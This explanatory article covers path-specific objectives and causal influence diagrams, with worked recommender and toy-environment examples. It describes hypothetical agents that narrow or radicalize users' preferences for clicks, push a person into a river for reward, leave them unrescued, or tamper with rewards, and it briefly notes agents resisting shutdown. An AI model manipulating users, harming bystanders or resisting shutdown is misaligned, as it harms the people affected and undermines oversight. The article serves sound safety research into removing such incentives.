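# What a path-specific agent still optimizes and which side effects it ignores

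## What is a path-specific objective?

A path-specific objective is a rule for scoring an artificial agent's actions. It counts an action's effect only if the effect reaches the agent's goal along causal paths that the designer has approved, and it measures the effect against a default action. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) proposed it in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* for cases in which an agent could do well by changing something that its designers do not want it to change on purpose, such as a person's political beliefs. An ordinary agent maximizes its expected return through every causal path open to it, while a path-specific agent, which maximizes a path-specific objective, gains nothing from such changes.

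### Recommender systems and user preferences

The usual example is a recommender system, the software that picks which posts a user of a social network sees. Suppose its designers reward it for clicks. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) points out that such a system can raise its score by predicting more accurately what its users will click on, or by changing the population of users so that their clicks are easier to predict. The designers intended only the first method, but the system is rewarded for both because both produce clicks.

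Stuart Russell, a computer scientist, claims in his 2019 book *Human Compatible* that social media algorithms already work this way. He argues that the best way to maximize clicks is to "change the user's preferences so that they become more predictable", and that people with extreme political views tend to be more predictable. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing…*, quotes this passage. The poster accepts the argument in principle but doubts that the systems of the time did this, because modifying people is hard and the gain would probably be too small to notice against noise and the larger gain from serving people's existing preferences. The strength of the incentive depends partly on how the system is trained. Carroll, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2022) argue in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender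 Systems* that systems trained over long horizons have a direct incentive to shift preferences to make them easier to satisfy.

Suppose a site can show a user either a mixed feed or a partisan feed today. The mixed feed earns 5 clicks today and doesn't change her tastes, while the partisan feed earns 4 and narrows them. Tomorrow the site shows its usual selection, which earns 5 clicks if her tastes are unchanged and 9 if they have narrowed. Over the two days the mixed feed brings 10 clicks and the partisan feed brings 13, so an ordinary agent shows the partisan feed, even though the user likes it less.

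The reward in this case counts only clicks, but the agent still has an incentive to narrow the user's tastes, because tastes affect clicks. Simply leaving tastes out of the reward therefore does not remove the incentive to influence them. Adding a term for tastes would require someone to write down which preferences people ought to have, and would give the agent an incentive to push users towards those preferences. Farquhar and colleagues look for a way to give the agent neither incentive.

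### Causal influence diagrams and the instrumental control incentive

Researchers use causal influence diagrams to state precisely when an agent has an incentive to influence something. A causal influence diagram is a graph with decision nodes for what the agent chooses, utility nodes for what it maximizes, and structure nodes for the other variables in the model. An arrow from X to Y means that X has a direct causal influence on Y. If Y is a decision node, the arrow means that the agent observes X before choosing. The arrows cannot form a loop. In the example of the two feeds, arrows run from the feed to today's clicks and to the user's tastes, and from her tastes to tomorrow's clicks.

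The graph gives only the structure. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) adds a function for every variable except the decision. Each function computes its variable's value from the variable's parents in the graph and the variable's own random term. The agent supplies the function for the decision, which is its policy.

Judea Pearl's notation $do(X=x)$ describes an intervention that replaces the function for X with the constant $x$ and leaves all the other functions unchanged. $Y_x$ is the value Y would take under this intervention. Interventions can be nested. If $\mathcal{U}$ is the number of clicks, Z the user's tastes and $a$ a feed, then $\mathcal{U}_{Z_a}$ is the number of clicks that would follow if the site showed the feed it actually shows, but the user had the tastes that feed $a$ would have given her.

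Everitt and colleagues use this nested quantity to define the instrumental control incentive. An agent that has observed $\mathrm{pa}$ has such an incentive on a variable X if, for every optimal policy $\pi^*$, there is some alternative action $a$ for which

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\left[\,\mathcal{U}_{X_a} \mid \mathrm{pa}\,\right] \neq \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\left[\,\mathcal{U} \mid \mathrm{pa}\,\right].$$

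They ask whether the agent's choice would matter if it could choose its influence on X separately from its influence on everything else. In the case above, it would. The optimal action is the partisan feed, which is worth 13 clicks. If the site keeps the partisan feed but the user has the tastes that the mixed feed would have left her with, the total falls to 4 + 5 = 9, so the other 4 clicks came from the partisan feed's effect on her tastes.

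The diagram alone, without any numbers, is often enough to determine whether an agent has an instrumental control incentive on a variable X. Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram with one decision admits this incentive if and only if a directed path leads from the decision through X to a utility node. If no path leads from the decision to X, no action can alter X, and if no path leads from X to a utility node, altering X makes no difference to the score. A missing path therefore rules out the incentive whatever the functions are. For the other direction, *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) takes any diagram that has such a path and constructs a model in which each variable on the path copies the one before it, so that the incentive exists in that model. This shows only that some choice of functions would produce the incentive, not that every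 choice would.

This definition is narrower than the earlier "intervention incentive" in *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019), which covers every variable the agent would benefit from setting. Carey and colleagues object that this includes outcomes the agent cannot bring about. A chess program, for example, would always have an intervention incentive on its opponent's immediate resignation. The newer definition includes only variables that the agent is, in the words of *Incentives from a causal perspective*, "both able and willing to control".

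*MONA* (2025) applies the graphical test to a method for training agents to optimize one step at a time under an overseer's approval. The paper shows that such an agent has a control incentive over the current state and its rewards but not over later states, whereas an ordinary reinforcement learning agent has one over all of them. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that the test does not show how strong an incentive is, and that whoever applies it must already know the causal relationships between the variables.

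The test suggests a remedy for the recommender. Carey and colleagues observe that the agent has an incentive to influence a user's opinions only if the posts affect those opinions and the opinions affect the clicks that the agent is rewarded for. Designers can do little to stop posts from influencing opinions, but they can change the reward. Instead of rewarding the agent for the user's actual clicks, they can reward it for the clicks predicted by a model of the user's original opinions. The agent then gains nothing by changing the user's opinions, because doing so doesn't change the prediction. This works only if the model doesn't reflect the influence of earlier posts, so one could, for instance, train it on users who each saw a single post. A path-specific objective generalizes this fix.

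### Delicate and robust state

Farquhar and colleagues model the agent's environment as a Markov decision process, the standard model of an agent that acts step by step, in which the next state and the reward depend on the current state and action. They split the state into a delicate state Z and a robust state S. For a recommender, they treat users' preferences as delicate and users' loyalty to the service as robust, assuming that it is improper to try to change what people like but fine to win their loyalty with good service.

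A state is delicate if it is both subtle and manipulable. "Subtle" means that it is hard to specify a reward for it. The paper lists five sources of subtlety:

- There may be no defensible ranking of the possible values, or it may be unethical to write one down, as with people's political views.
- A ranking may exist, but nobody trusts the designers to describe it correctly.
- The reward may be impossible to enforce. If Z is the physical implementation of the reward function, an agent that alters Z may also have removed the penalty for altering it.
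- The law may forbid the reward. An agent that deliberately moves the market price of an asset may be guilty of market manipulation.
- The designers may choose to keep Z out of the reward because of the role they have given the agent, much as a judge may have to apply the law without regard to political consequences.

"Manipulable" means that deliberate action can easily bring about harm. To apply "deliberate" to software, Farquhar and colleagues count an influence as intentional when the agent has an incentive to influence the state and does so. This definition requires no claim about how the agent works internally.

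Removing the incentive leads to safe results only if the delicate state is also what the paper calls stable, meaning that actions not aimed at it are unlikely to harm it. The paper illustrates how something can be both manipulable and stable with a puzzle box, which opens at once when someone presses the right spots but stays shut when they fumble with it at random or even use it as a mallet.

The paper also relates stability to the distinction between security and safety in computing. A secure system withstands people who mean to damage it, and a safe one withstands ordinary use. Requiring users to type a repository's name before deleting it makes accidents rarer, but delays a malicious user by only a few seconds. Path-specific objectives suit settings that are safe in this sense but not secure.

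Stability is an assumption about the world that the mathematics doesn't guarantee. A single example of harmless-looking behaviour with a bad result is enough to refute it, but establishing it is much harder. A manipulable state, by definition, fails under some behaviours, so the paper concludes that any case for stability has to be contingent, empirical and a matter of degree. It suggests, only as a hypothesis, that political beliefs might be relatively stable because most people can think critically and are subject to many competing influences. A later section covers the evidence.

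### The objective and why it removes the incentive

The formal tool is the path-specific effect, which Pearl defined in 2001. The total effect of a change in X on Y is the difference between Y under the new value of X and Y under a reference value. A path-specific effect is the difference that results when the new value of X travels only along selected arrows in the graph. For every other arrow, the variable at its head receives the input it would have had under the reference value. Medical researchers have used such effects to measure how a treatment works through some causal pathways and not others.

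Farquhar and colleagues turn this measurement into something to maximize. The agent's candidate action $a$ takes the place of the new value, and a default action $\bar{a}$ takes the place of the reference. Write $\pi$ for the policy that the agent expects to follow at later steps and $\mathbf{Z}_{\bar a}$ for the values that the delicate state would have taken under the default action. The score of action $a$ is then, up to a constant,

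$$\mathcal{U}_{\pi,\,\mathbf{Z}_{\bar a},\,a}.$$

This is the utility that would result from action $a$ if the delicate state developed as it would under the default action. Computing it takes two simulations. The first runs the default action and records what happens to the delicate state. The second runs the candidate action, overwriting the delicate state at every step with the recorded values, and adds up the rewards. The constant is the utility of the default action, which is the same for every candidate and so does not change their ranking.

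If the default in the two-feed example is the mixed feed, which leaves the user's tastes unchanged, the path-specific agent scores both feeds using those unchanged tastes. The partisan feed then scores 4 clicks for today and 5 for tomorrow, 9 in all, while the mixed feed scores 10, so the agent shows the mixed feed. It doesn't count the 4 additional clicks that made the partisan feed attractive to the ordinary agent, because they came only from the change in tastes.

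Proposition 1 of the paper gives the general result, using a graph of a process with several steps. From the moment of the decision onwards, the graph is edited to remove the arrows from actions to the delicate state and from the robust state to the delicate state. The arrows from the robust state must also be removed because an action could otherwise affect the delicate state indirectly. For example, a recommender might increase a user's loyalty, which would make her visit more often, and frequent visits would change her tastes. Without these arrows, no directed path leads from the action to the delicate state, so by the graphical test there can be no instrumental control incentive on it.

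By the second half of the proposition, the path-specific objective equals the ordinary return in a modified model, where the delicate state takes its values from the default action. An agent that is optimal for the path-specific objective in the real environment is therefore optimal for the ordinary return in the modified model, so we have to read its incentives from the modified model's graph, which lacks some of the arrows. The real environment still has all of them, and posts still change tastes there, because the designers changed only how the agent is scored.

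Arrows out of the delicate state remain in the graph, so the agent can take a user's tastes into account when it chooses a post. The proof requires that the values replacing the delicate state not depend, even indirectly, on the agent's current action. If they do, the incentive returns.

The proof places no other restriction on the default. Farquhar and colleagues describe three ways of setting it, from simulating a trusted policy to freezing the delicate state at its present value, which the next section compares. Freezing the state gives the fix that Carey and colleagues proposed for the recommender. Farquhar and colleagues show that several other proposals are also special cases of path-specific objectives, including methods that keep an agent from tampering with its own reward function. In *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, Sahbane (2023) applied the objective to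 two simple games by removing the paths that give an agent a reason to deceive.

Experiments in the real environment cannot identify these path-specific effects when they extend beyond a single time step. The score refers to a world in which the agent has taken action $a$ while the user's tastes have followed a different action, and no experiment can produce that combination. Designers must therefore compute the score in a simulator or make further assumptions about the causal structure. Farquhar and colleagues note that even an inaccurate approximation removes the agent's incentive to control the delicate state, provided that it contains no path from the action to that state. The inaccuracy still makes the score a worse measure of everything else.

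### Taylor's rule

The idea predates the term "path-specific objective". In *Maximizing a quantity while ignoring effect through some channel*, Jessica Taylor (2016) described a rule for an agent that should ignore what it achieves through a variable B, and she credits Chris Olah with the original idea. In her example, the agent maximizes a reward signal C, and B is the source code of the program that produces the signal. The agent should seek reward but have no reason to rewrite the code.

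Let $d$ and $d'$ be probability distributions over the agent's actions. Taylor defines

$$v_d(d') = \mathbb{E}\left[\,U(C)\,\right], \quad A \sim d,\;\; A' \sim d',\;\; B \sim P(B \mid do(A)),\;\; C \sim P(C \mid do(A'),\, do(B)).$$

The formula contains two actions. The action $A$ is drawn from $d$ and determines what happens to B. The action $A'$ is drawn from $d'$ and, together with that B, determines the outcome C. Taylor calls a distribution $d$ optimal if no $d'$ makes $v_d(d')$ higher than $v_d(d)$. So the agent's behaviour must be a best response to the state of B that it produces.

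In the example of the two feeds, with the user's tastes as B, the rule selects the mixed feed. If the agent always showed the partisan feed, the user's tastes would be narrow. With those tastes taken as given, the mixed feed would score 5 + 9 = 14 and the partisan feed 13, so always showing the partisan feed is not optimal. If the agent always shows the mixed feed, the mixed feed scores 10 and the partisan feed 9, so the agent has no reason to switch.

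In other cases no single action satisfies the rule. A commenter on the post describes a game in which the agent outputs 0 or 1, an opponent sees the output and copies it, and the agent earns a point only if the two numbers differ. The agent's actual score is always zero. Under Taylor's rule the optimal behaviour is to toss a fair coin, which gives a calculated score of one half because the rule treats the opponent's number as independent of the agent's. Taylor uses Kakutani's fixed-point theorem to show that a solution always exists, though it may be a random mixture of actions.

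Taylor's rule in effect uses the agent's own behaviour as the default. A reply to her post, *A brief note on factoring out certain variables*, suggests using a separate distribution over actions that the agent does not optimize, which amounts to cutting the arrow from the action to B. This is close to the default action in the 2022 paper. One commenter objected that such a default may have little relation to what the agent actually does. If humans would not press the shutdown button under the default, the agent will be confident that nobody will press it and will make no effort to check.

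Farquhar and colleagues present their objective as a generalization of Taylor's. Her post mostly considers single decisions and has no separate robust state, while they follow how both kinds of state interact over many steps. Taylor noted her rule's similarity to utility indifference, an older method for making an agent neutral about its own shutdown. A variant called causal indifference, in which the human's instruction is the variable to ignore, is itself a path-specific objective.

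### Influence without an incentive

An agent may change a variable without aiming to. Several other AI safety methods penalize an agent for altering its surroundings, whatever its reason, but a path-specific objective contains no such penalty. Krueger and colleagues had already distinguished an agent with no incentive to change human preferences from one with an incentive to preserve them. They often prefer the first, because people also change their minds after hearing good arguments or evidence, and an agent with an incentive to preserve their preferences would have a reason to prevent this.

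The definition of an instrumental control incentive does not cover side effects. Everitt and colleagues note when they introduce it that all optimal policies might affect a variable in one particular way, but there is no instrumental control incentive on that variable as long as it has no influence on utility. Carey and colleagues add that the absence of an incentive means little in practice if one variable can act as a proxy for another, since an incentive on the proxy may lead to the same decisions. Farquhar and colleagues warn alongside the proof of Proposition 1 that a policy trained in this way "may still systematically affect" the delicate state as a side effect of pursuing some other objective.

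Changing one number in the earlier case produces this result. Suppose the partisan feed earns 6 clicks today instead of 4 because the user happens to enjoy it. With her tastes held at their default values, it now scores 6 + 5 = 11, against 10 for the mixed feed. The path-specific agent shows the partisan feed only because it earns more clicks today, and the user's tastes narrow just as they would under an ordinary agent.

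## What does a path-specific agent still optimize?

A path-specific agent ignores what it could gain by changing the delicate state, but it still maximizes its other gains over as many future steps as its designers choose.

In the edited graph from Proposition 1, an action can still affect the reward directly, as when a user clicks on a post because she likes it. It can also change the robust state, which affects later rewards. A recommender still caters to its user's tastes, but it plans for the tastes she would have had by default.

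### Loyalty as a means to more clicks

Suppose the site from the earlier example has another feed, made up of serial stories that break off at an exciting point. This feed gets 4 clicks today, one fewer than the mixed feed, but it brings the user back twice tomorrow instead of once. With her tastes held at their default values, each visit tomorrow gets 5 clicks. The serial feed scores 4 + 5 + 5 = 14 and the mixed feed scores 5 + 5 = 10, so the path-specific agent shows the serials. It gives up a click today to change the user in a way that gets more clicks tomorrow, as an ordinary agent does when it narrows her tastes. The objective allows this plan only because the designers put her loyalty in the robust state.

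The recommender experiment by Farquhar and colleagues also treats loyalty as robust. It reuses a simulation by Krueger and colleagues in which loyalty determines how often each type of user visits. A directed path runs from the agent's choice of article through loyalty and visits to clicks. The objective leaves that path intact, so by the graphical test the agent can have an instrumental control incentive on loyalty.

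The graph doesn't distinguish loyalty earned by good service from loyalty that comes from habit. An objective that protects only tastes also leaves the agent with an incentive to drive away users who are hard to predict, because driving them away changes who visits rather than what any visitor likes. Krueger and colleagues give the example of a media outlet whose inflammatory articles attract people with extreme views and alienate moderates. In their runs, which used no path-specific objective, a single type of user typically made up the whole audience after a few hundred steps. Farquhar and colleagues say that deciding what counts as delicate is a complicated ethical decision.

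### The barging example

Farquhar and colleagues built a tiny environment to show what the objective does. An agent tries to reach an ice-cream cone before it melts. It can take a long path, but the ice cream will melt before it arrives. It can also take a short path beside a river, where a person stands in the way. Its third option is to barge into the person and push them into the water.

| Action | Person on the path | Person in the river |
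|---|---|---|
| Long path | Reward 1, episode ends | Reward 1, episode ends |
| Short path | Nothing happens | Reward 10, episode ends |
| Push | Person falls in the river, reward 0 | Nothing happens |

The ordinary agent pushes the person and takes the short path, earning a total of 10. To judge the behaviour, the paper also computes a corrected return that subtracts 11 points for a push, which leaves this agent with −1. In a case this simple, the designers could put the penalty into the reward. The paper leaves it out because it stands for a judgment that designers could not write down for a real delicate state.

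The person's position is the delicate state. In the simulation that computes the path-specific agent's score, the designers hold this position at "on the path". Pushing the person therefore doesn't clear the short path in the simulation, so the short path always earns 0, while the long path earns 1. The agent takes the long path and receives 1 on both the ordinary and the corrected return. Farquhar and colleagues note that the low ordinary return is not a mistake, because the reward function does not contain everything the designers care about.

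However, the payoffs don't penalize delay. Pushing the person and then taking the long path would also score 1 in the simulation, the same as setting off at once. The objective therefore removes the agent's incentive to push but doesn't discourage pushing. In this example, a small discount on later rewards would be enough to make leaving the person alone the better choice.

The agent also observes where the person really is. If the person falls into the river for some other reason, the designers' simulation starts with the person in the river, the short path scores 10, and the agent takes it. The paper demonstrates this with an agent that has a 10% chance of acting at random at each step. Occasionally, this agent pushes the person by accident on its first step and deliberately takes the short path on its second. The paper reports an average return of 1.43, or 0.9 with the penalty. The average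 is above 1 without the penalty because each of these rare accidents earns 10 points, and below 1 with it because each accident also subtracts 11.

They regard this flexibility as desirable in many cases. An agent that never took the short path would do worse even on the corrected return, since it would incur the penalty for the accident and then walk the long way round. Still, the path-specific agent collects the same 10 points that a deliberate push would have brought. The objective excludes these points only while the agent is deciding whether to push.

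### Three baselines

The frozen position in this example is the simplest of three baselines that Farquhar and colleagues propose. Let $t$ be the time of the decision and $\bar z$ the value that the simulation assigns to the delicate state $n$ steps later. The options are

$$\bar z \sim p_{\bar\pi}(Z_{t+n}\mid s_t,z_t), \qquad \bar z \sim \hat p(z_{t+n}\mid z_t,s_t), \qquad \bar z = z_t.$$

The formula on the left is the policy baseline. Designers choose a policy $\bar\pi$ that they trust, simulate it from the current state, and record how the delicate state develops. The middle formula is the state baseline, which replaces the simulated policy with a rule $\hat p$ that designers write down for how the delicate state tends to change. The formula on the right is the fixed-state baseline, which keeps the delicate state as it is now. Farquhar and colleagues consider the policy baseline the most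 principled and offer the other two as heuristics. A fixed state is suitable when designers can record the current value and expect it to change little.

An example in the comments on *Maximizing a quantity while ignoring effect through some channel* shows the difference. An agent sees the result of a coin toss and then makes either a paperclip or a staple. Afterwards, someone presses a button if the coin landed heads. Paperclips have value only if the person presses the button, and staples only if they don't. We would like the agent to make paperclips after heads and staples after tails, without trying to influence the button. Under Taylor's rule, the agent ignores the coin and always makes whichever product is worth more, because the rule scores it in a hypothetical world where the coin it sees carries no information about the button.

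With a policy baseline, the agent gets this right because the simulation starts from the observed state, which includes the coin, and so predicts a press after heads. A fixed-state baseline would hold the button at "not pressed", so the agent would make staples even after heads. An agent with a fixed-state baseline responds to a change in the delicate state once it has happened, but doesn't prepare for a change it could predict.

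A policy baseline lets the agent plan around any change the trusted policy would have caused, including a harmful one. In the recommender experiment, Farquhar and colleagues use random recommendations as the trusted policy. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* uses the same reference and calls the resulting changes "natural preference shifts", though its method penalizes departures from them. In the simulation, users become more interested in whatever they see, so even a baseline of random recommendations includes some influence from the service.

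Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) point out in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* that doing nothing can be a disastrous default for an agent in continuous control of something. If the agent is driving on a highway, doing nothing would probably cause a crash. They discuss methods that penalize an agent for its impact, but the problem also affects path-specific objectives. Suppose designers class the passengers' condition as delicate and use inaction as the default. In the simulation, the passengers are then injured in a crash whatever the agent does, so the agent gains nothing by keeping them safe. Lindner and colleagues call the design of safe baselines for continuous control an open problem.

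The quality of the state baseline depends on its rule. For the recommender, Farquhar and colleagues assume that each user's preference for their favourite kind of article grows slightly at every step. The agent can prepare for this stronger preference but gets no credit for speeding up the change. If the rule is wrong, the agent prepares for tastes that users never develop.

In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) examine what such baselines permit when people's preferences change. They compare eight objectives, including one that judges every outcome by the preferences a person had at the start and another that uses the preferences the person would have developed if the system had done nothing. They find that both can still lead a system to change people's preferences. They list the 2022 paper on path-specific objectives as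 implicitly using something similar to the second. However, these two objectives fix only the preferences used to evaluate an outcome, whereas a path-specific objective also overrides the delicate state where it affects the robust state.

Their example, adapted from Derek Parfit, is a man whose greatest ambition is to be a poet but who isn't pursuing it. An AI assistant could motivate him to become one, but he would come to dislike the life. Judged by his original preferences, the best policy is to get him to become a poet and keep him at it, even though he would rate every later step at −10. Using the preferences he would have developed without the assistant gives the same result, because he would have kept his ambition. A path-specific agent with either baseline has the same reason to help him become a poet, provided it can do so by some route outside the delicate state, such as finding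 him a publisher. Its score doesn't count the resulting change in his preferences, which is a side effect.

### A baseline that moves with the agent

All three formulas start from the state at time $t$, so the baseline changes whenever the agent makes a new decision. Farquhar and colleagues consider this an advantage over a method that Krueger and colleagues call context swapping. That method rotates several learners through parallel copies of the environment so that a learner doesn't collect the benefits of its own earlier actions. Farquhar and colleagues attribute the method's poor results over many steps to the copies diverging after the start.

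The moving baseline helps in the case of the unhappy poet. An agent that judged everything by his original ambition would keep encouraging him indefinitely. If the designers instead freeze his current preferences at each decision, the agent starts acting on his dislike of poetry once he develops it.

But the baseline also includes any damage the agent has already done. Suppose we add a fourth action to the barging example, pulling the person out of the river, with a reward of 0. The agent has just pushed the person in by accident, and the simulation now holds the person's position fixed at "in the river". Taking the short path scores 10. Rescuing the person first and then taking the short path also scores 10, minus any penalty for delay, because in the simulation the person stays in the river even after the rescue. The agent therefore has no reason to rescue the person, and any penalty for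 delay gives it a reason not to.

Keeping the baseline at its original value, "on the path", would stop the agent from profiting from the push. The short path would then score 0 even after the accident, so the agent would take the long path instead. But it still wouldn't rescue anyone, whatever the baseline, because a rescue changes only the person's position, and the simulation sets that position regardless of what the agent does.

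Impact penalties work differently. Slides by Carey, Fox and Everitt (2023), *Towards Causal Foundations of Safe AI*, summarize them as "(Try to) avoid change" and path-specific objectives as "Don't try to change". An agent penalized for every departure from a baseline can have a reason to undo its actions, depending on the baseline. In *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures*, Vika (2020) describes a baseline that designers recompute at each step as the result of doing nothing from then on. If an agent opens the front door on its way to the shop, the open door is the default from the next step onwards, so the agent has no incentive to close it.

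In Vika's other example, an agent accelerates a car, which then continues at constant speed toward a red light and a pedestrian. The agent incurs the penalty for the predicted collision when it accelerates, whether or not it brakes later. By the time it approaches the light, hitting the pedestrian is the default outcome, so driving on brings no further penalty, while braking probably would.

If designers instead compute the baseline once from the starting state, the agent has a reason to brake, but it may also undo things it should leave alone. Vika discusses an agent that earns a reward for taking a vase off a conveyor belt before it falls and breaks, as do Lindner and colleagues. The vase would have broken without the agent, so the agent can collect the reward and then put the vase back on the belt to reduce its measured impact. Vika suggests rewarding the agent for as long as the vase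 is intact. Lindner and colleagues object that an agent which keeps earning rewards after finishing its task has a reason to prevent its own shutdown, and they conclude that the problem needs a new kind of baseline.

A path-specific agent has no reason to put the vase back if the vase is part of the delicate state, or to close the door if the door is. The baseline determines only which state of affairs the agent plans for. When the baseline moves, the agent plans for one that its own earlier actions helped produce.

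This can keep a harmful influence going indefinitely. In another example from Carroll and colleagues, an agent can show a man called Bob conspiracy theories, which make him a believer or keep him one, or do nothing, in which case he returns to his original views. He wants to see such material whenever he is a believer and never otherwise. Suppose Bob is a believer today and the default is to do nothing. If the designers compute the baseline once, the agent's score uses a believer's preferences for today and Bob's original preferences for every later day. So the agent shows him the material today and plans to stop tomorrow.

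If the baseline is recomputed tomorrow, Bob will still be a believer because of what the agent showed him today. The calculation will give the same result, so the agent will show him the material again. This repeats every day, although the agent never gets credit for keeping Bob a believer. In a comment on Vika's post, Stuart Armstrong calls the step-by-step impact penalty time-inconsistent, and the term also fits an agent that plans each day to stop tomorrow.

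Bob's case falls under what *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020) calls an impact incentive. The term covers both variables an agent has an instrumental control incentive to influence and variables that optimal behaviour changes as a predictable side effect.

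## How can an agent manipulate people when it has no incentive to?

A path-specific agent changes people's opinions when the content that changes them also earns the most for permitted reasons, as the partisan feed did once it earned 6 clicks. An invented example shows when cutting the path prevents this and when it doesn't. A news site shows a reader either article A or article B today. She clicks on A with probability 0.60 and on B with probability 0.55. A doesn't change her opinions, but B radicalizes her with probability 0.3. Tomorrow she clicks on the site's usual article with probability 0.5, or 0.9 if she has been radicalized. Her opinions are the delicate state, and the default action is to show A.

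If the site shows B, the probability of a click tomorrow is 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.62. The ordinary agent expects 0.55 + 0.62 = 1.17 clicks from B and 0.60 + 0.50 = 1.10 from A, so it shows B. The path-specific agent holds tomorrow's probability at 0.5 for both articles. It scores B at 1.05 and A at 1.10, so it shows A.

Now suppose an editor writes a better headline for B, and the reader clicks on it with probability 0.65. Nothing else changes.

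| B's click rate today | Agent | Score of A | Score of B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | Ordinary | 1.10 | 1.17 | B |
| 0.55 | Path-specific | 1.10 | 1.05 | A |
| 0.65 | Ordinary | 1.10 | 1.27 | B |
| 0.65 | Path-specific | 1.10 | 1.15 | B |

When B has the better headline, the path-specific agent also shows B, and the reader faces the same 0.3 risk as with an ordinary agent.

B's influence on the reader adds 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12 clicks tomorrow. The ordinary agent counts these clicks, so it shows B whenever B's click rate today is above 0.48. The path-specific agent doesn't count them, so it shows B only if the rate is above 0.60. Cutting the path therefore changes the choice only when B's click rate is between 0.48 and 0.60. Above 0.60, both agents show B. The path-specific agent ignores the size of the risk, so it would still score B at 1.15 and show it even if B were certain to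 radicalize the reader.

Cutting the path can produce influence that an ordinary agent would avoid. Suppose radicalized readers tend to leave the site, and click tomorrow with probability 0.1 instead of 0.9. With the better headline, the ordinary agent expects 0.65 + 0.38 = 1.03 clicks from B, so it shows A, but the path-specific agent still shows B.

A comment on *Counterfactual control incentives*, a 2021 post by Stuart Armstrong and Rebecca Gorman, gives a longer example in which cutting the path works well. A site suggests five posts in turn, and the user leaves the first time she doesn't follow a link. She follows a link to a cat post with probability 0.5 and to a panda post with probability 0.4, but once she has read one panda post, she follows every later panda link. Five panda posts bring 2 clicks on average and five cat posts about 0.97, so an ordinary agent shows pandas. An agent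 that scores every post by her original opinions expects about 0.66 clicks from the pandas, so it shows cats.

The same commenter points out that an agent can choose only among the posts it has, so if all of them change opinions, any choice it makes will too. *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models* (Carey, 2024) describes a less extreme case, in which users already prefer to click on the persuasive videos before their preferences have changed. How often popular posts are also influential on a real service, and how far people's preferences drift as a result, are empirical questions.

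### The impact incentive

Carey defines the impact incentive, which also covers by-products of this kind, by comparing optimal policies with a baseline policy $\pi'$. Let $W_\pi$ be the value that a variable W takes under policy $\pi$, $\delta$ a measure of the distance between two values, and $c$ a threshold. An agent has an incentive to impact W if every optimal policy $\pi$ satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\,\delta(W_{\pi},\, W_{\pi'})\,\right] > c.$$

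In the example of the two articles, suppose the baseline is to show A, and the distance is 1 if the reader's opinions differ from what they would have been under the baseline and 0 otherwise. With the better headline, the path-specific agent's only optimal policy is to show B, and the expected distance is 0.3. The agent therefore has an impact incentive on her opinions for any threshold below 0.3. With the old headline, its only optimal policy is to show A, so the distance is 0 and the agent has no impact incentive. It has no instrumental control incentive on her opinions with either headline.

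A diagram with one decision admits an impact incentive on W if and only if there are directed paths from the decision to W and from the decision to a utility node. These paths can be entirely separate, so the test is easier to satisfy than the one for an instrumental control incentive, which requires the path to utility to pass through W.

Carey first notes that if no path leads from the decision to W, no policy can alter W. If no path leads from the decision to a utility node, every policy is optimal, including the baseline, so an agent can be optimal without departing from it. To prove the other direction, Carey takes a diagram with both paths and constructs a model in which the decision is 0 or 1 and every variable on the paths copies it. Only a decision of 1 is optimal, so W ends up at 1, whereas a baseline policy of choosing 0 would have left it at 0.

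To apply the test to a path-specific agent, we draw a diagram with both the reader's actual opinions and the default opinions that the score uses. The choice of article affects both her actual opinions and the calculated clicks. No arrow runs from her actual opinions to the calculated clicks, so the agent can't have an instrumental control incentive on those opinions, but it can still have an impact incentive. To rule out the impact incentive too, designers would have to stop the articles from affecting her opinions or stop them from affecting the score, and the second option would leave the agent with nothing to optimize.

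### When the learned model credits the wrong variable

The example of the two articles assumes that the agent's score uses the correct probabilities, but in practice someone has to estimate them from data. Armstrong and Gorman argue that these estimates can bring the manipulation back. They criticize the fix by Carey and colleagues, which scores posts by a user's original opinions, and test it on mobile games that sell equipment. They cite a patent for a system that matches a new player against a stronger one who carries an expensive item. The new player loses, concludes that the item made the difference, and buys it.

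Suppose an agent chooses the player's opponents and earns money from her purchases. The designers don't want it to distort her ranking of the items, so they calculate its score using her original ranking instead of her current one. They still use her current knowledge of the game, because a match may legitimately teach her something.

In Armstrong and Gorman's first case, the game sells a plain longsword and a flashy sword that costs more but works just as well. The player learns that swords are useful whichever one her opponent carries, so her knowledge is the same after either match. Only the flashy sword distorts her ranking of the two. Once the score restores her original ranking, the agent predicts that she will buy the cheaper sword in both cases, so it has no reason to prefer the opponent with the flashy one.

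They then replace the flashy sword with a flashy mace. An opponent who carries the mace distorts the player's ranking and also teaches her how to use a mace. Her ranking and her knowledge now have mutual information, which means that each helps predict the other. To compute the score for this opponent, the agent needs to know what a player would buy if she had learned to use a mace but kept her original ranking. No such player appears in the data, and two different models fit that data.

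| Player's knowledge | Player's ranking | In the data? | Prediction if ranking drives purchases | Prediction if knowledge drives purchases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sword | Original | Yes | Longsword | Longsword |
| Mace | Overrates the mace | Yes | Mace | Mace |
| Mace | Original | No | Longsword | Mace |

The fix works if the agent learns the model in which ranking drives purchases, but not if it learns the one in which knowledge drives them. In that case, restoring the original ranking does not change the purchases the agent predicts, so it still expects to sell the mace and picks the opponent who carries it.

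This result is compatible with Proposition 1. The score holds the ranking at its original value, so the agent has no instrumental control incentive on it. But the learned model attributes the income from maces to the player's knowledge, which the objective allows the agent to change. The mace therefore wins because of money the player spends as a result of her distorted ranking, whereas Article B, with its better headline, won because of clicks that had nothing to do with radicalization.

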